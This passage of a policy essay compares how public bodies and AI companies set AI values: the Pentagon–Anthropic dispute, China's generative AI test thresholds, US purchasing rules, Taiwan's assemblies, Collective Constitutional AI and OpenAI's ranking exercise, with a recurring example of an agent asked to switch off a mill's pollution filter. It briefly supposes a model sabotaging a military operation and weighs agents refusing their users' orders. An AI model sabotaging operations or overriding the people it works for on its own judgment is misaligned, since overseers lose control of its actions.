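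Anthropic did not control what the armed forces could do with other companies' models. Hegseth had told Anthropic's staff that he had many other vendors, and the company had offered to help the Pentagon switch. The California court accepted that the Pentagon could choose its supplier, but objected to penalties that went further, such as Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

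MacAskill and Davidson suggested that clear rules could prevent a clash like the one they imagined, in which a model sabotaged a military operation. In the real dispute, the rules were clear and Claude had sabotaged nothing, but the two sides disagreed about the rules themselves. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials warned the ruling may discourage developers from adopting safeguards. A ministry that funded an altruistic model would have to consider whether another part of the same government might punish the supplier for delivering it.

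### China's core socialist values

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Anyone who provides or uses such a service must uphold "core socialist values". The Communist Party lists twelve of these: prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony for the nation; freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law for society; patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness for individuals. The measures also prohibit discrimination, violence, obscenity, and content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity.

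Many people outside China would accept most of the twelve words that make up its core socialist values, but in China the Communist Party interprets them. "Democracy", for example, does not include the right to vote the Party out of office.

A 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, turns the rule into tests. It lists 31 risks, eight of which concern core socialist values. A company must write at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 50 on each of those eight risks, and test its model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company must also prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, so a developer cannot pass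 by making its model refuse all questions about politics.

The 90% figure is an overall score, so a model can reach it while failing on a particular subject. If 25 of the 1,000 questions concern one risk and the model answers all 25 badly, it can still score 97.5%. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that China's internet regulator was testing models itself rather than relying only on companies' results, with many questions about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping.

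Studies of model answers suggest that the controls affect what users can learn. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, 2026) reports that DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused about a third of 145 questions about Chinese politics, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Party narratives four times as often as the American models it used for comparison, though the centre belongs to a rival government.

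These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the 2023 rule. Chinese models learn partly from an already censored Chinese internet, so they might give some of the same answers even if their developers did nothing to censor them. Others can also change these answers if they are able to modify the model. In 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to answer the questions the original avoided.

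None of this shows whether the rule makes models friendlier, although friendliness is one of the twelve values. The standard covers some harm to outsiders, such as damage to a person's health, reputation or privacy. But its tests examine the content a model generates, not whether an agent would notice a town downstream, so an obedient agent at the mill could pass every test on patriotism and still switch off the filter.

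### Buying a model and licensing one

A purchasing rule and a rule for all public services leave companies in very different legal positions.

| | US purchasing rule | Chinese rule for public services |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies selling language models to federal agencies | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China |
| When officials check | When they buy the model and during the contract | Before many services launch, and afterwards |
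| What a company can do if it disagrees | Sell to other customers | Give up the public market in mainland China |
| Main penalty | Loss of payment or of the contract | Suspension of the service, with further penalties under other laws |

American law also limits what the government can demand as a customer. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the US Supreme Court allowed Congress to tell the federal arts agency to consider "general standards of decency" when it awards grants. In 2013 the court struck down a rule that required organisations to adopt a policy against prostitution to receive federal money for fighting HIV. The government may choose what it pays for, but it may not use the payment to control what recipients say in the rest of their work. On this reasoning, the federal government can ask for a neutral model for its own offices but probably cannot make the seller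 provide the same model to everyone else.

A developer may sell the government's version to everyone to avoid maintaining two versions, but a small country may buy too little to make this worthwhile.

A licensing rule for all public services has one advantage for altruism. In the example of ten million users, it could remove obedient agents from sale, whereas a purchasing rule would leave everyone free to switch to one. But the same licensing system can also require silence about a massacre, and users cannot choose one kind of control without the other.

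### Whether a state should pay for a view of the good

Some philosophers would object to a government funding altruistic AI even if it used no censorship or punishment. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that a just state may not subsidise opera, theatre or universities merely because they are excellent in themselves. Citizens have different ideas of a good life, so a state that spends taxes on one group's ideal makes the others pay for something they have no reason to value. On this view, a ministry could fund a careful AI agent to prevent the harm careless ones do, such as poisoning water, but not on the grounds that self-sacrifice is noble.

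Rawls allowed an exception for projects that citizens agree to pay for, if they also agree more or less unanimously on how to divide the cost. Suppose one million of the ten million people object to the prosocial default and refuse to use it. The other nine million could pay for the €10 million of research, at €1.11 each. Their agents produce €45 million of benefit a year, or €4.50 for each of the ten million people. A user who pays €1.11 in tax and loses €2 to delays and warnings is still €1.39 better off in the first year. The objectors would not have to pay for the research, but they would still have to live among other people's agents.

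Ronald Dworkin, another liberal philosopher, sought to justify public support for culture in *Can a Liberal State Support Art?* (1985). He doubted that a market test could settle whether such support was justified, because today's culture shapes what later generations will be able to value. He argued that the state should protect the richness and diversity of the culture as a whole, without deciding which works are best. He therefore preferred broad support, such as tax relief for donations, to grants for particular institutions, at least where private donors did not narrow the range of culture.

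On Dworkin's approach, a government would pay for methods and tools that many groups could use to train models on their own charters, rather than commission one official altruistic model. This also partly meets Laukkonen and colleagues' objection to central definitions of the good life. The weakness is that diversity has no special value when an agent is about to pollute a river. A town on the river needs every mill's agent to notice the harm, and a variety of agents that includes some indifferent ones gives it little protection.

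Joseph Raz rejected the demand that governments be neutral. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he argued that freedom is valuable because it lets people choose among worthwhile ways of living, and that some of these survive only with public support. He concluded that a government may encourage good options and discourage empty ones, so long as it leaves people a wide choice. It can often do this without coercion, for example by honouring artists or giving grants to community centres.

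Raz's view fits the market for AI agents quite well. If the state stays out, users choose the obedient agent because it saves each of them €2, so staying out also favours one kind of character. The usual objection is that taxpayers have no choice about paying and officials may be wrong about what is worthwhile. That is a good reason for modest grants and public criteria, but it also applies to museums, which most democracies fund.

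The neutrality objection is weaker against promoting altruism than against promoting opera, because altruism is at least partly about what people owe one another rather than one idea of a good life. Rawls himself counted helping someone in danger as a duty when the helper can do so without excessive risk or loss. A state that promotes this duty is closer to enforcing justice than to favoring some people's tastes.

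### Whether altruism is partisan

Whether people object to a government funding altruistic AI depends on how altruistic the AI is meant to be. Hardly anyone in any party thinks it is wrong to pull a drowning stranger out of a canal. People do disagree about whether the law should require it. Germany and France punish those who fail to help when they safely could, while most American states impose no general duty to help. But both sides of this dispute about coercion would admire the rescuer.

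Redistributing income is different. Suppose an AI agent runs a company's payroll and considers moving €1,000 a year from a manager who earns €100,000 to a cleaner who earns €20,000. The agent can measure each effect with a logarithm, as in the example of the river budget:

Cleaner's gain: ln(21,000 / 20,000) ≈ 0.049

Manager's loss: ln(100,000 / 99,000) ≈ 0.010

The gain is nearly five times the loss, so an agent that gave everyone's welfare equal weight would recommend the transfer and then another. Many voters would object for unselfish reasons. They may think the manager is entitled to her salary, or that such transfers discourage work and leave everyone poorer. Rawls accepted that reasonable citizens disagree about how to help the worst-off.

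Under the same formula, the agent would save the drowning stranger. A government therefore cannot train a model to maximise everyone's welfare without also giving it a position on taxes and wages. It could instead fund a narrower disposition, limited to helping people in serious danger when doing so requires little of the user. The agent would then report a gas leak in the cleaner's flat but would not intervene over her pay.

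Partisanship is also harder for an AI agent to avoid than for a human rescuer, because the agent has no resources of its own and has to use its user's. The person who jumps into the canal gets her own clothes wet, but even a rescue by an agent is a small transfer from its user to someone else. A ten-second warning is unlikely to bother anyone, but an agent that left the filter running would be spending €2 million of the mill's money, and a voter who dislikes redistribution could reasonably see that as similar.

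Political parties can disagree about helping people even when those people are in danger. Parties that agree about rescuing someone from a canal disagree about rescuing migrants from an overcrowded boat, because they disagree about what a rescue at sea will encourage. A funder looking for values that nearly all citizens share would find broader agreement about the canal rescue than about the boat rescue.

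### Whether a model can be neutral

A government cannot avoid these disputes by asking for a model with no values, because no such model exists. At the mill, the obedient agent acts in the manager's favor and the harm-avoiding agent acts in the town's. An agent that refused to touch the filter controls would also benefit the town, because the filter would stay on.

Neutrality in answers is easier to approach, but there is more than one standard for it. In a hypothetical case, 95% of studies of a pesticide find that it kills fish, 60% of the public believes this, and the country's two main parties take opposite sides. A model could give both positions equal space, give the sceptics 40% to match public opinion, or give them 5% to match the evidence. The American principles conflict here, since truth-seeking favours matching the evidence and neutrality between parties favours equal space. M-26-04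 does not rank the principles, and suggests only that truth-seeking will probably matter more for some tools, such as one that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

Prompt pairs measure only whether a model treats matching requests from opposing sides alike, which is a limited kind of neutrality. If a model refuses 15% of requests from one side and 5% of matching requests from the other, a developer can fix the difference. The test does not show whether the answers are true. A model could argue equally well for and against a pesticide and still mislead people who ask factual questions about it.

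*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) borrows Raz's observation that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and sensibly recommends ways to approximate it. For a buyer, this means naming a standard and the questions it covers. A vendor can meet a requirement such as "Do not favour a party when explaining a tax bill", whereas "Be neutral" mostly lets whoever marks the answers decide what counts as neutral.

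### When the government changes

Political capture happens when whoever holds office uses a programme for their own side's purposes. An American purchasing rule is easy to capture because a president can rewrite it without Congress. The Department of Energy notes that new memoranda on AI replaced the previous administration's in April 2025. M-26-04 will expire in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it. GSA's clause changed twice in under seven months under the same president.

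A new government can repeal such a rule or keep its wording and interpret it differently. "Unsolicited ideological content" could mean lectures about diversity under one administration and praise for tradition under the next. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that even the accuracy requirement leaves room for an administration with a political agenda, although he thought the final clause was much harder to misuse than the drafts. The former officials who supported Anthropic also warned that the ruling gives this and future administrations "authorization to punish any company that falls out of favor".

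A change of government could also redirect a programme for altruistic AI. One government might fund agents that warn about pollution. The next might keep the budget but ask for agents that warn about illegal immigration, and its supporters would also describe this as protecting strangers from harm. Both uses could be called altruistic because each government would choose whose welfare to count.

How much publicly funded work survives an election depends on what the money has already paid for. Published training methods remain available, and users can keep open models they have downloaded. A new government can quickly repeal a purchasing rule, but models trained under it keep their dispositions until developers replace them. A developer that expects the rules to reverse every few years has a reason to build the model least likely to offend either side, which would probably be an obedient one.

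## Public assemblies and votes on how AI should behave

American and Chinese officials decided what an AI's values should mean largely without asking the people affected. Since 2023, Taiwan's digital ministry, Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked members of the public how AI should behave. None of them aimed to make AI altruistic, but a government that wanted citizens to write an altruistic charter would probably start from one of their methods.

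### Volunteers in Taipei and Tainan

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs became a partner of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) in May 2023, according to the ministry's *Alignment Assemblies*. CIP is a non-governmental organisation that develops ways for the public to steer new technology. In a speech recorded in the ministry's *Moda Holds Deliberative Workshops to Discuss Development and Ethical Issues*, Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, argued that a single company often trains a model for the whole world, and that such a model tends to favour particular groups.

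Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs collected opinions online and then held one workshop each in Taipei and Tainan. Most participants were volunteers from an ideas competition, and the organisers invited the rest as experts. The ministry's *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops* acknowledges that designers were heavily overrepresented and that some participants may not have fully understood the topics. The six themes included copyright, education and the government's own use of AI, but none concerned how an AI agent should treat outsiders.

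The ministry still wanted the workshops to shape a model. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, Tang said staff were using the transcripts to align TAIDE with a charter, as Anthropic does with Claude. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that Taiwan's science council built TAIDE, a public language model, on Meta's Llama, partly to reflect Taiwanese culture and values. Neither the ministry nor the council appears to have published a test of how the workshops changed TAIDE's behaviour.

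The two cities expected very different things of AI, and Tang later said that each had produced its own charter. It is unclear how one model could follow both. Tang prefers having many models, and in a Taipei Times report (2025) described each language or cultural community training its own AI, with these AIs communicating with one another. This would work well for translation or schoolwork but badly for managing a shared river, because a town downstream would get dirty water if the city upstream had trained its agents to ignore pollution, whatever the town had taught its own.

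### A sample recruited by text message

For its next assembly, in March 2024, the ministry sent 200,000 text messages to randomly chosen people and received 1,760 usable replies. The organisers picked participants to match the population by age, sex and region, and 447 people spent an afternoon in small online groups. They questioned experts and filled in the same questionnaire before and after. This was a much better sample than the 2023 volunteers, although fewer than 1% of the people contacted gave usable replies and about 88% of participants had been to college. The participants discussed how large online platforms should use AI against false information and did not write principles for a model.

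Support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell from about 83% to 56% during the discussion, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*. One weakness of the method was that participants scored each proposal separately, so they never had to choose between them. After the discussion, 85.3% agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility for the accuracy of information, and 86.2% agreed that the government should. At least 71.5% must therefore have agreed with both, although only one can have primary responsibility. The Swiss survey had the same weakness because it asked about each article of the charter in turn.

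In April the Ministry of Digital Affairs met Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss what the public had asked for. The ministry reported that Meta and OpenAI had preliminarily agreed to let a government centre evaluate their models. The government was also drafting an anti-fraud law that covered deepfakes in advertisements. Tang has since said that 85% of the assembly agreed to a package of proposals, and has credited the assembly with a 94% fall in advertisements impersonating people within a year. The ministry's report gives approval figures for each proposal but mentions no vote on a package. If the advertisements did fall that far, new legal duties on the platforms probably contributed more than the assembly did.

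### A charter written by 1,002 Americans

Anthropic and CIP went further in 2023 by training a model on principles that members of the public had written. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such people had given poor answers in a pilot. They could not balance the sample by race.

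Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because changing a chatbot's charter could not enable it to report anything. Agents can now send messages and place calls, so this statement would be among the most relevant in a vote on altruistic AI. It resembles Forethought's example of the AI that reports a doomsday cult's orders.

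The researchers kept the statements with the broadest support until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's own charter at the time. They then trained one model to follow this public charter and another to follow Anthropic's, with no other differences between the two. The charters shared about half their concepts. The public charter put more weight on impartiality and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities, and more of it described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

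One public principle, adapted from Isaac Asimov's stories about robots, came close to altruism. It favoured the response least likely to injure someone "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The words about inaction are important because they would stop an agent from ignoring pollution from a second mill, which an agent built only to avoid causing harm could do.

The model trained on the public charter was as good at language and mathematics as the other model and showed less social bias on all nine dimensions that the researchers tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model declined to answer. But Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether either model followed its charter. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. At the mill, it would have had to decide whether being helpful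 mattered more than preventing harm through inaction.

Anthropic had no obligation to use the result. In 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the charter for its Claude 3 models.

### OpenAI's ranking exercise

OpenAI asked people to judge answers instead of principles. In August 2025, after pilot studies with around 1,000 people, it published *Collective alignment*, the results of a further exercise. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third in the United States. All of them could read English. Each saw between 5 and 20 requests on which reasonable people might disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking.

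A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's charter, the Model Spec. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers turned these into proposed changes, sometimes by hand and sometimes with a model that suggested new wording and tested whether it increased agreement with the participants.

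OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which proposals to adopt. According to LLMBase, a news site, they rejected requests to allow erotica and political content tailored to particular audiences. They had a reason to reject the political request, at least, because someone who judges one answer at a time cannot see the effect of a model writing a million persuasive messages. But the reviewers worked for the company whose product was in question, and nobody checked with the participants that the proposals reflected what they meant. OpenAI also said that a change was less likely to succeed the higher it ranked in the Spec's order of authority, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users cannot override. The company says it is still investing in collective alignment.

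Ranking answers is a better test than approving principles one at a time, because participants must choose between an answer that obeys the mill's manager and one that refuses. They may still overlook outsiders, such as the people in the town, if the request is only "switch off the filter to cut costs".

### Majorities that go in a circle

The obvious method of combining people's rankings can fail. Suppose 300 citizens rank three principles for a publicly funded agent: serve the user, put neighbours first, or count everyone in the world equally. They fall into three groups of 100.

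| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business owners | Serve the user | Neighbours first | Everyone equally |
| Townspeople | Neighbours first | Everyone equally | Serve the user |
| Cosmopolitans | Everyone equally | Serve the user | Neighbours first |

All three rankings make sense. The business owners expect their costs to rise as the agent's concern extends to more people. The townspeople want the agent to help people nearby and, failing that, prefer one that helps anyone to one that helps only its owner. The cosmopolitans would rather have a plain tool than an agent that favours locals.

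In votes between two principles at a time, "serve the user" beats "neighbours first", "neighbours first" beats "everyone equally", and "everyone equally" beats "serve the user", each by 200 to 100. Whichever principle the ministry adopts, two-thirds of the citizens would prefer a particular alternative.

This gives power to whoever sets the agenda. If the chair holds a vote between two of the principles and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. A chair who wanted an obedient agent would hold the first vote between the other two principles.

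Arrow's theorem means that no voting rule removes the problem entirely. It applies to any rule that turns people's rankings of three or more options into a single consistent ranking for society. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet four conditions at once. The rule must work whatever rankings people submit. If everyone prefers one option to another, society must too. Society's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. And there must be no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences society follows no matter what everyone else wants.

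Majority voting between pairs fails because it sometimes produces a circle instead of a ranking. A points system avoids circles but breaks the third condition. Suppose a first choice earns 2 points and a second choice earns 1. Sixty people rank the user first, neighbours second and everyone third. Forty rank neighbours first, everyone second and the user third. "Neighbours first" wins by 140 points to 120. If the forty now move "serve the user" up to second place, "serve the user" wins by 160 to 140, although nobody has changed which of the two they prefer.

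Some votes can still give a stable result, despite the theorem. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that majority preferences do not cycle when opinions lie along a single line. If the only choices for the mill's agent are to obey, to warn and then obey, or to refuse, most people at either end will prefer the middle to the opposite extreme. Suppose 40% want it to obey, 25% want a warning and 35% want it to refuse. If everyone at either end ranks the warning second, it beats obedience by 60 to 40 and refusal by 65 to 35. A ministry could therefore avoid many cycles by asking narrow questions, though somebody would have to choose them.

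Polis avoids circular rankings in another way, by having people vote on each statement separately instead of ranking them. The resulting list of approved principles has no order of priority, so the model has to set one.

### Support from opposed groups

Huang and colleagues did not simply count votes. Polis sorts people into groups that tend to vote alike, and in this experiment it found two. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the shares of each group that agreed with it:

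score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

A statement that one group strongly supports and the other strongly opposes scores close to zero. The lowest score for any statement in the public charter was 0.723. A hypothetical vote on the mill, with 700 people in group A and 300 in group B, shows how such a rule works.

| Principle | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
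| Refuse orders that harm neighbours | 90% | 20% | 69% | 0.18 |
| Obey every lawful order | 25% | 95% | 46% | 0.24 |
| Warn the user before harming neighbours | 90% | 85% | 89% | 0.77 |
| Be considerate | 98% | 97% | 98% | 0.95 |

A simple majority vote would adopt refusal even though most of group B opposes it. The bridging rule offers a way out of the deadlock by dropping both principles the groups disagree on and keeping the warning, which was neither group's first choice but which both can accept.

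However, "be considerate" scores highest, and it gives the agent no guidance about the filter. In the real experiment, the charter included a principle about being respectful. Altruism is at a particular disadvantage under this rule because it requires the user to give something up, and the people who expect to do so are likely to form a group and vote no. A bridging rule will therefore tend to select principles about good manners and honesty, and perhaps a few warnings.

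The result also depends on how many groups the software finds, so a principle can drop out even if nobody's opinion changes. A principle that 90% of every group supports scores 0.81 with two groups and 0.73 with three, but 0.66 with four, which is below the experiment's threshold.

### Keeping disagreement in the training data

A developer can give the model all the conflicting judgements instead of settling disagreements before training. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated a chatbot's answers to questions about gender on qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Raters disagreed about 85% of the time. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives saw more emotional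 awareness in them than liberals did.

The researchers then trained seven small models on the toxicity ratings, handling the disagreements in five ways. Another language model scored the toxicity of the trained models' outputs.

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
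| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting did. Part of that difference could come from having more training data, and requiring full agreement must have discarded most of the answers. But averaging leaves about as many examples as majority voting and did nearly as well as keeping every rating. Averaging seems to help because it preserves how strongly a minority objected. If two people find an answer harmless and a third finds it vile, a majority vote records only that it was harmless.

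It is less clear that this would work for altruism. Nearly everyone wants less toxicity, and disagreements are mostly about where it begins. But people disagree about whether an agent should spend its owner's money on strangers at all, and averaging their ratings may produce an agent that neither side would choose. Ali and colleagues also found that models reflected the views of the people whose ratings they were trained on. A model trained on women's ratings was less toxic than one trained on men's, so the choice of raters affects which values a model learns.

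### Starting from values that nearly everyone shares

John P. Nelson thinks governments should begin with what people already agree about. His *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) draws on the policy scholar Barry Bozeman's idea of public values, the goals that almost everyone in a political community endorses even when they disagree about how to reach them. In Bozeman's survey of more than 2,000 Americans, over 90% supported principles including free speech, equal access to civil rights, gender equality and physical safety, and over 80% supported access to health care, privacy and the protection of minority interests.

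This approach is attractive because it is stable. Opinions about a new technology can change within months, but the values behind them change slowly, and many of those values already appear in constitutions, laws and court decisions. A government that relied on these values would not have to invent a moral theory for its AI or ask citizens to judge a machine they barely know.

Nelson admits that people who agree on a value in the abstract can still disagree about how to apply it. Americans support fairness, for example, but still fight over affirmative action. Nelson's list of public values includes public health and environmental health, which favour the town below the mill, and widely shared prosperity, which might favour the mill. Nelson therefore wants citizens to learn about particular technologies and discuss them together, and American states to try different policies. The list works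 best as a reminder of what to check, since an official who had to consider environmental health before approving the mill's agent would at least ask about the river.

### Citizens, outsiders and moral experts

The best argument for letting citizens decide is that in a common vote they choose for everyone, rather than only for themselves. The ten million users who would each switch to an obedient agent would still choose the prosocial default if they were voting for everybody. Citizens also pay for the programme and live with its mistakes, and those who have suffered a harm may recognise it sooner than an engineer would.

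This argument covers only people who can vote, and the town downstream may lie across a border. Some political philosophers conclude that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. OpenAI's sample moved a little in that direction by including people from 19 countries, though OpenAI chose them for variety and not because of any particular harm. But as the philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007, no one can tell who is affected until the decision has been made, so the list of voters would have to include nearly everyone who might be. People not yet born and animals such as trout cannot vote under any system, so someone has to speak for them.

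Others would give more weight to people who have studied ethics. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that someone trained in moral reasoning, with good information and time to think, is more likely than others to reach a sound conclusion. Experts may notice that a popular principle has terrible implications or leaves out animals. But moral philosophers disagree about as deeply as anyone does, so a ministry could get almost any charter it wanted by choosing which philosopher to ask. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust also found that ethics professors behave no better than their colleagues on most of the measures studied, including voting and returning library books.

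The philosopher David Estlund objects that even a reliable moral expert does not automatically have the right to rule. Expert control of research grants is easier to justify, because specialists judge methods that most people cannot assess, whereas a charter tells an agent how to treat people who could have expressed a view themselves. It is more defensible for moral experts to find the hard cases and set out the arguments, as the speakers did for Taiwan's assembly, and leave the choice to others.

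### Whether majorities silence minorities

A vote can be fair and still produce an agent that treats some people badly. If 50 of a town's 1,000 households rely on wells beside the river, the other 950 could choose an agent that protects only the public water supply. They might do so without ill will, because nobody mentioned the wells.

The bridging rule was meant to guard against this, and it protects a minority that votes as a block. It gives less protection to people the software doesn't recognise as a group. If the 50 well owners agree with their neighbours about everything else, Polis will place them in a larger cluster, which could show 90% or 95% support even though all 50 object. The rule can also protect a group that has no good claim to protection, such as mill owners who don't want the river discussed.

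Fixed rights are a more dependable safeguard. A government could decide before any vote that no agent may knowingly endanger a person's drinking water, and let the public vote on the rest. Bozeman's survey suggests that many voters would accept such limits, since more than 80% of the Americans he asked supported protecting minority interests. Courts and legislatures already treat some questions as matters of rights and leave others to the majority, though they argue constantly about which questions belong in each group.

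### Consultation without authority

Critics say these exercises let the public give opinions but not make decisions. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes citizens' deliberation, compares OpenAI's efforts to market research. In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams to try out democratic methods, but their findings were only advisory. The institute also criticises the experiment by Anthropic and CIP, because the public charter shaped only one part of training and the company made every other decision. Some of the statements collected, such as "AI should be more convenient", suggest that participants had learned too little about the task. The institute has a stake in the matter because it plans to run a rival process, but the facts support its criticism, since both companies chose the questions and could ignore the answers.

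People who ran the exercises have reached similar conclusions. *Recursive Public*, a report by vTaiwan, a Taiwanese civic group that worked with OpenAI, argues that deliberation has to connect to power and to outcomes that matter to the participants. Taiwan's 2024 assembly came closer to this than either company's exercise because the ministry that organised it could take the results to the platforms and to the people drafting a law, though the ministry was also free to disregard them.

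Another problem with giving such groups binding power is that they would not be accountable to voters. Nobody elected the 1,002 Americans on Polis, and voters could not remove a survey company's sample if its charter turned out badly. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes most attempts to democratise AI on related grounds. In a passage that the Odyssean Institute quotes, he calls them "resource intensive" and "morally myopic", and would rather make existing administrative bodies more democratic. At the mill, that might mean an environmental regulator that holds open hearings, answers to elected politicians and has the power to require a filter. At least for harms it foresees, such a regulator could do more for the town than a thousand people voting on how a chatbot should behave.

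## How the cases differ and how a funding body could be built

Public bodies and companies have decided in at least eight different ways whose values an AI system should follow.

| Case | Who pays | Who defined the values | Definition | Test of success | Who can change it | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, Britain | Government, charities, companies | AI Security Institute staff | AI that works "according to our goals" | Usable research results | The institute and ministers | No set route for the public |
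| VALAWAI, EU | The EU | The European Innovation Council set the theme, researchers did the rest | "Universal, European and personal values" | Trials with social media, robots and medical decisions | The researchers, within the grant | No set route for the public |
| In the Moment, US | Department of Defense | Contractors chose the attributes, each medic supplies a target | Decisions like a chosen medic's | Similarity to the medic, and medics' trust | Whoever sets the target | Users can override the system, patients cannot |
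| Apertus, Switzerland | Public institutions | The developers | A charter of 11 articles | A model judge's scores and a survey | The developers, or anyone for their own copy | Anyone, but nobody has to reply |
| Purchasing rule, US | Federal agencies, as customers | The president and the budget office | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | Vendors' documents and paired prompts | The president | Vendors, by reply or in court |
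| Rule for public services, China | Developers | The Communist Party and regulators | Core socialist values | At least 90% acceptable answers | The Party and regulators | Companies can leave the market |
| Assemblies, Taiwan | The digital ministry | Volunteers, later a recruited sample | Opinions on the ministry's topics | Questionnaires before and after (2024) | The ministry | Participants, during the event |
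| Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises | The companies and a non-profit partner | Members of the public, after staff filtered their views | Approved principles or ranked answers | Tests of bias and ability, or agreement with participants | The companies | Participants, without a veto |

None of these tests would show whether an agent told to switch off a filter would consider the town downstream. The people in the last column who can object effectively are mostly users and vendors, while patients and townspeople have to hope someone else speaks for them.

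The programmes differ most in what happens when a system fails. An American vendor can lose its contract and a Chinese vendor can lose its market, but a researcher whose method fails only has to report the failure. The bodies with enforcement power also tend not to be the ones that consult the public. The American and Chinese governments can enforce their definitions but did little to consult the public about them, while the assemblies' organisers consulted the public extensively but could enforce almost nothing. A government that wanted both enforcement power and public consultation would have to build an institution for the purpose, and it could borrow from several existing ones.

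### An arm's-length research council

In arm's-length funding, a body that ministers cannot direct decides individual awards of public money. British research councils have long worked roughly this way. Under the Haldane principle, which Parliament wrote into law in 2017, ministers set budgets and broad priorities while experts judge individual proposals.

Australia's experience shows why the law matters. In 2017 and 2018 the education minister, Simon Birmingham, vetoed 11 humanities grants, worth about A$4.2 million, that the Australian Research Council had recommended. The public learned of the vetoes only when a senator asked about them. In 2024 the Australian parliament gave most of these decisions to an independent board.

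A minister might veto a grant such as one to study whether AI agents should warn people about pollution, so a funder of altruistic AI would need legal protection against vetoes from the start. The drawback is that ministers could not stop a foolish grant either. The protection also does not cover the total budget, as the Alignment Project's missing second round showed.

### A fixed share for ethics

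The American agencies behind the Human Genome Project set aside an unusually generous 3% to 5% of their genome budgets for research on the project's ethical, legal and social implications. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage and Bryson, 2016) nevertheless reports a widespread view that this research changed neither policy nor the technical work.

That judgement may be a little harsh. Some of the research informed the American debate on genetic discrimination, and in 2008 Congress banned such discrimination in health insurance and employment. But the law came 18 years after the project began, and it governed insurers and employers, not the scientists sequencing the genome.

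The same thing could easily happen with altruistic AI. Philosophers with their own budget might write well about future generations while an engineer in another building set the discount factor. Brundage and Bryson recommend building ethics into technical projects instead, with earmarked money to train students. In the river example, the philosopher would then be present when the engineer chose the discount factor.

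Integration has drawbacks too. An ethicist whose salary comes out of an engineer's grant may hesitate to say the project is a bad idea. The spending also becomes harder to track, as Brookings feared when the National Science Foundation folded fairness research into its general budget. A funder could require each team to spend a minimum share of its grant on ethical questions and report that spending separately, which would keep the work inside the project and make the spending visible.

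### A public AI provider

Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, define public AI as publicly accessible models that public bodies fund, provide and govern. It could be a "public option" that competes with commercial chatbots, a national agency like a health service, or a network of library-like organisations that help people use various models. They argue that a government learns things by building AI that it cannot learn by regulating it, and that public AI inherently includes an enforceable form of democratic input.

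Apertus is a reason to doubt the second claim, since its developers wrote the charter themselves. Public ownership gives voters someone to complain to, but they can influence the model's values only if the provider has a procedure for it.

In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, Schneier expects a public option to set a baseline of price, quality and ethical practice that companies must match. This is plausible for price and quality, because customers will switch if they find the public model cheaper or better. It is much less plausible for altruism, because the people who benefit from an agent's altruism don't choose the agent.

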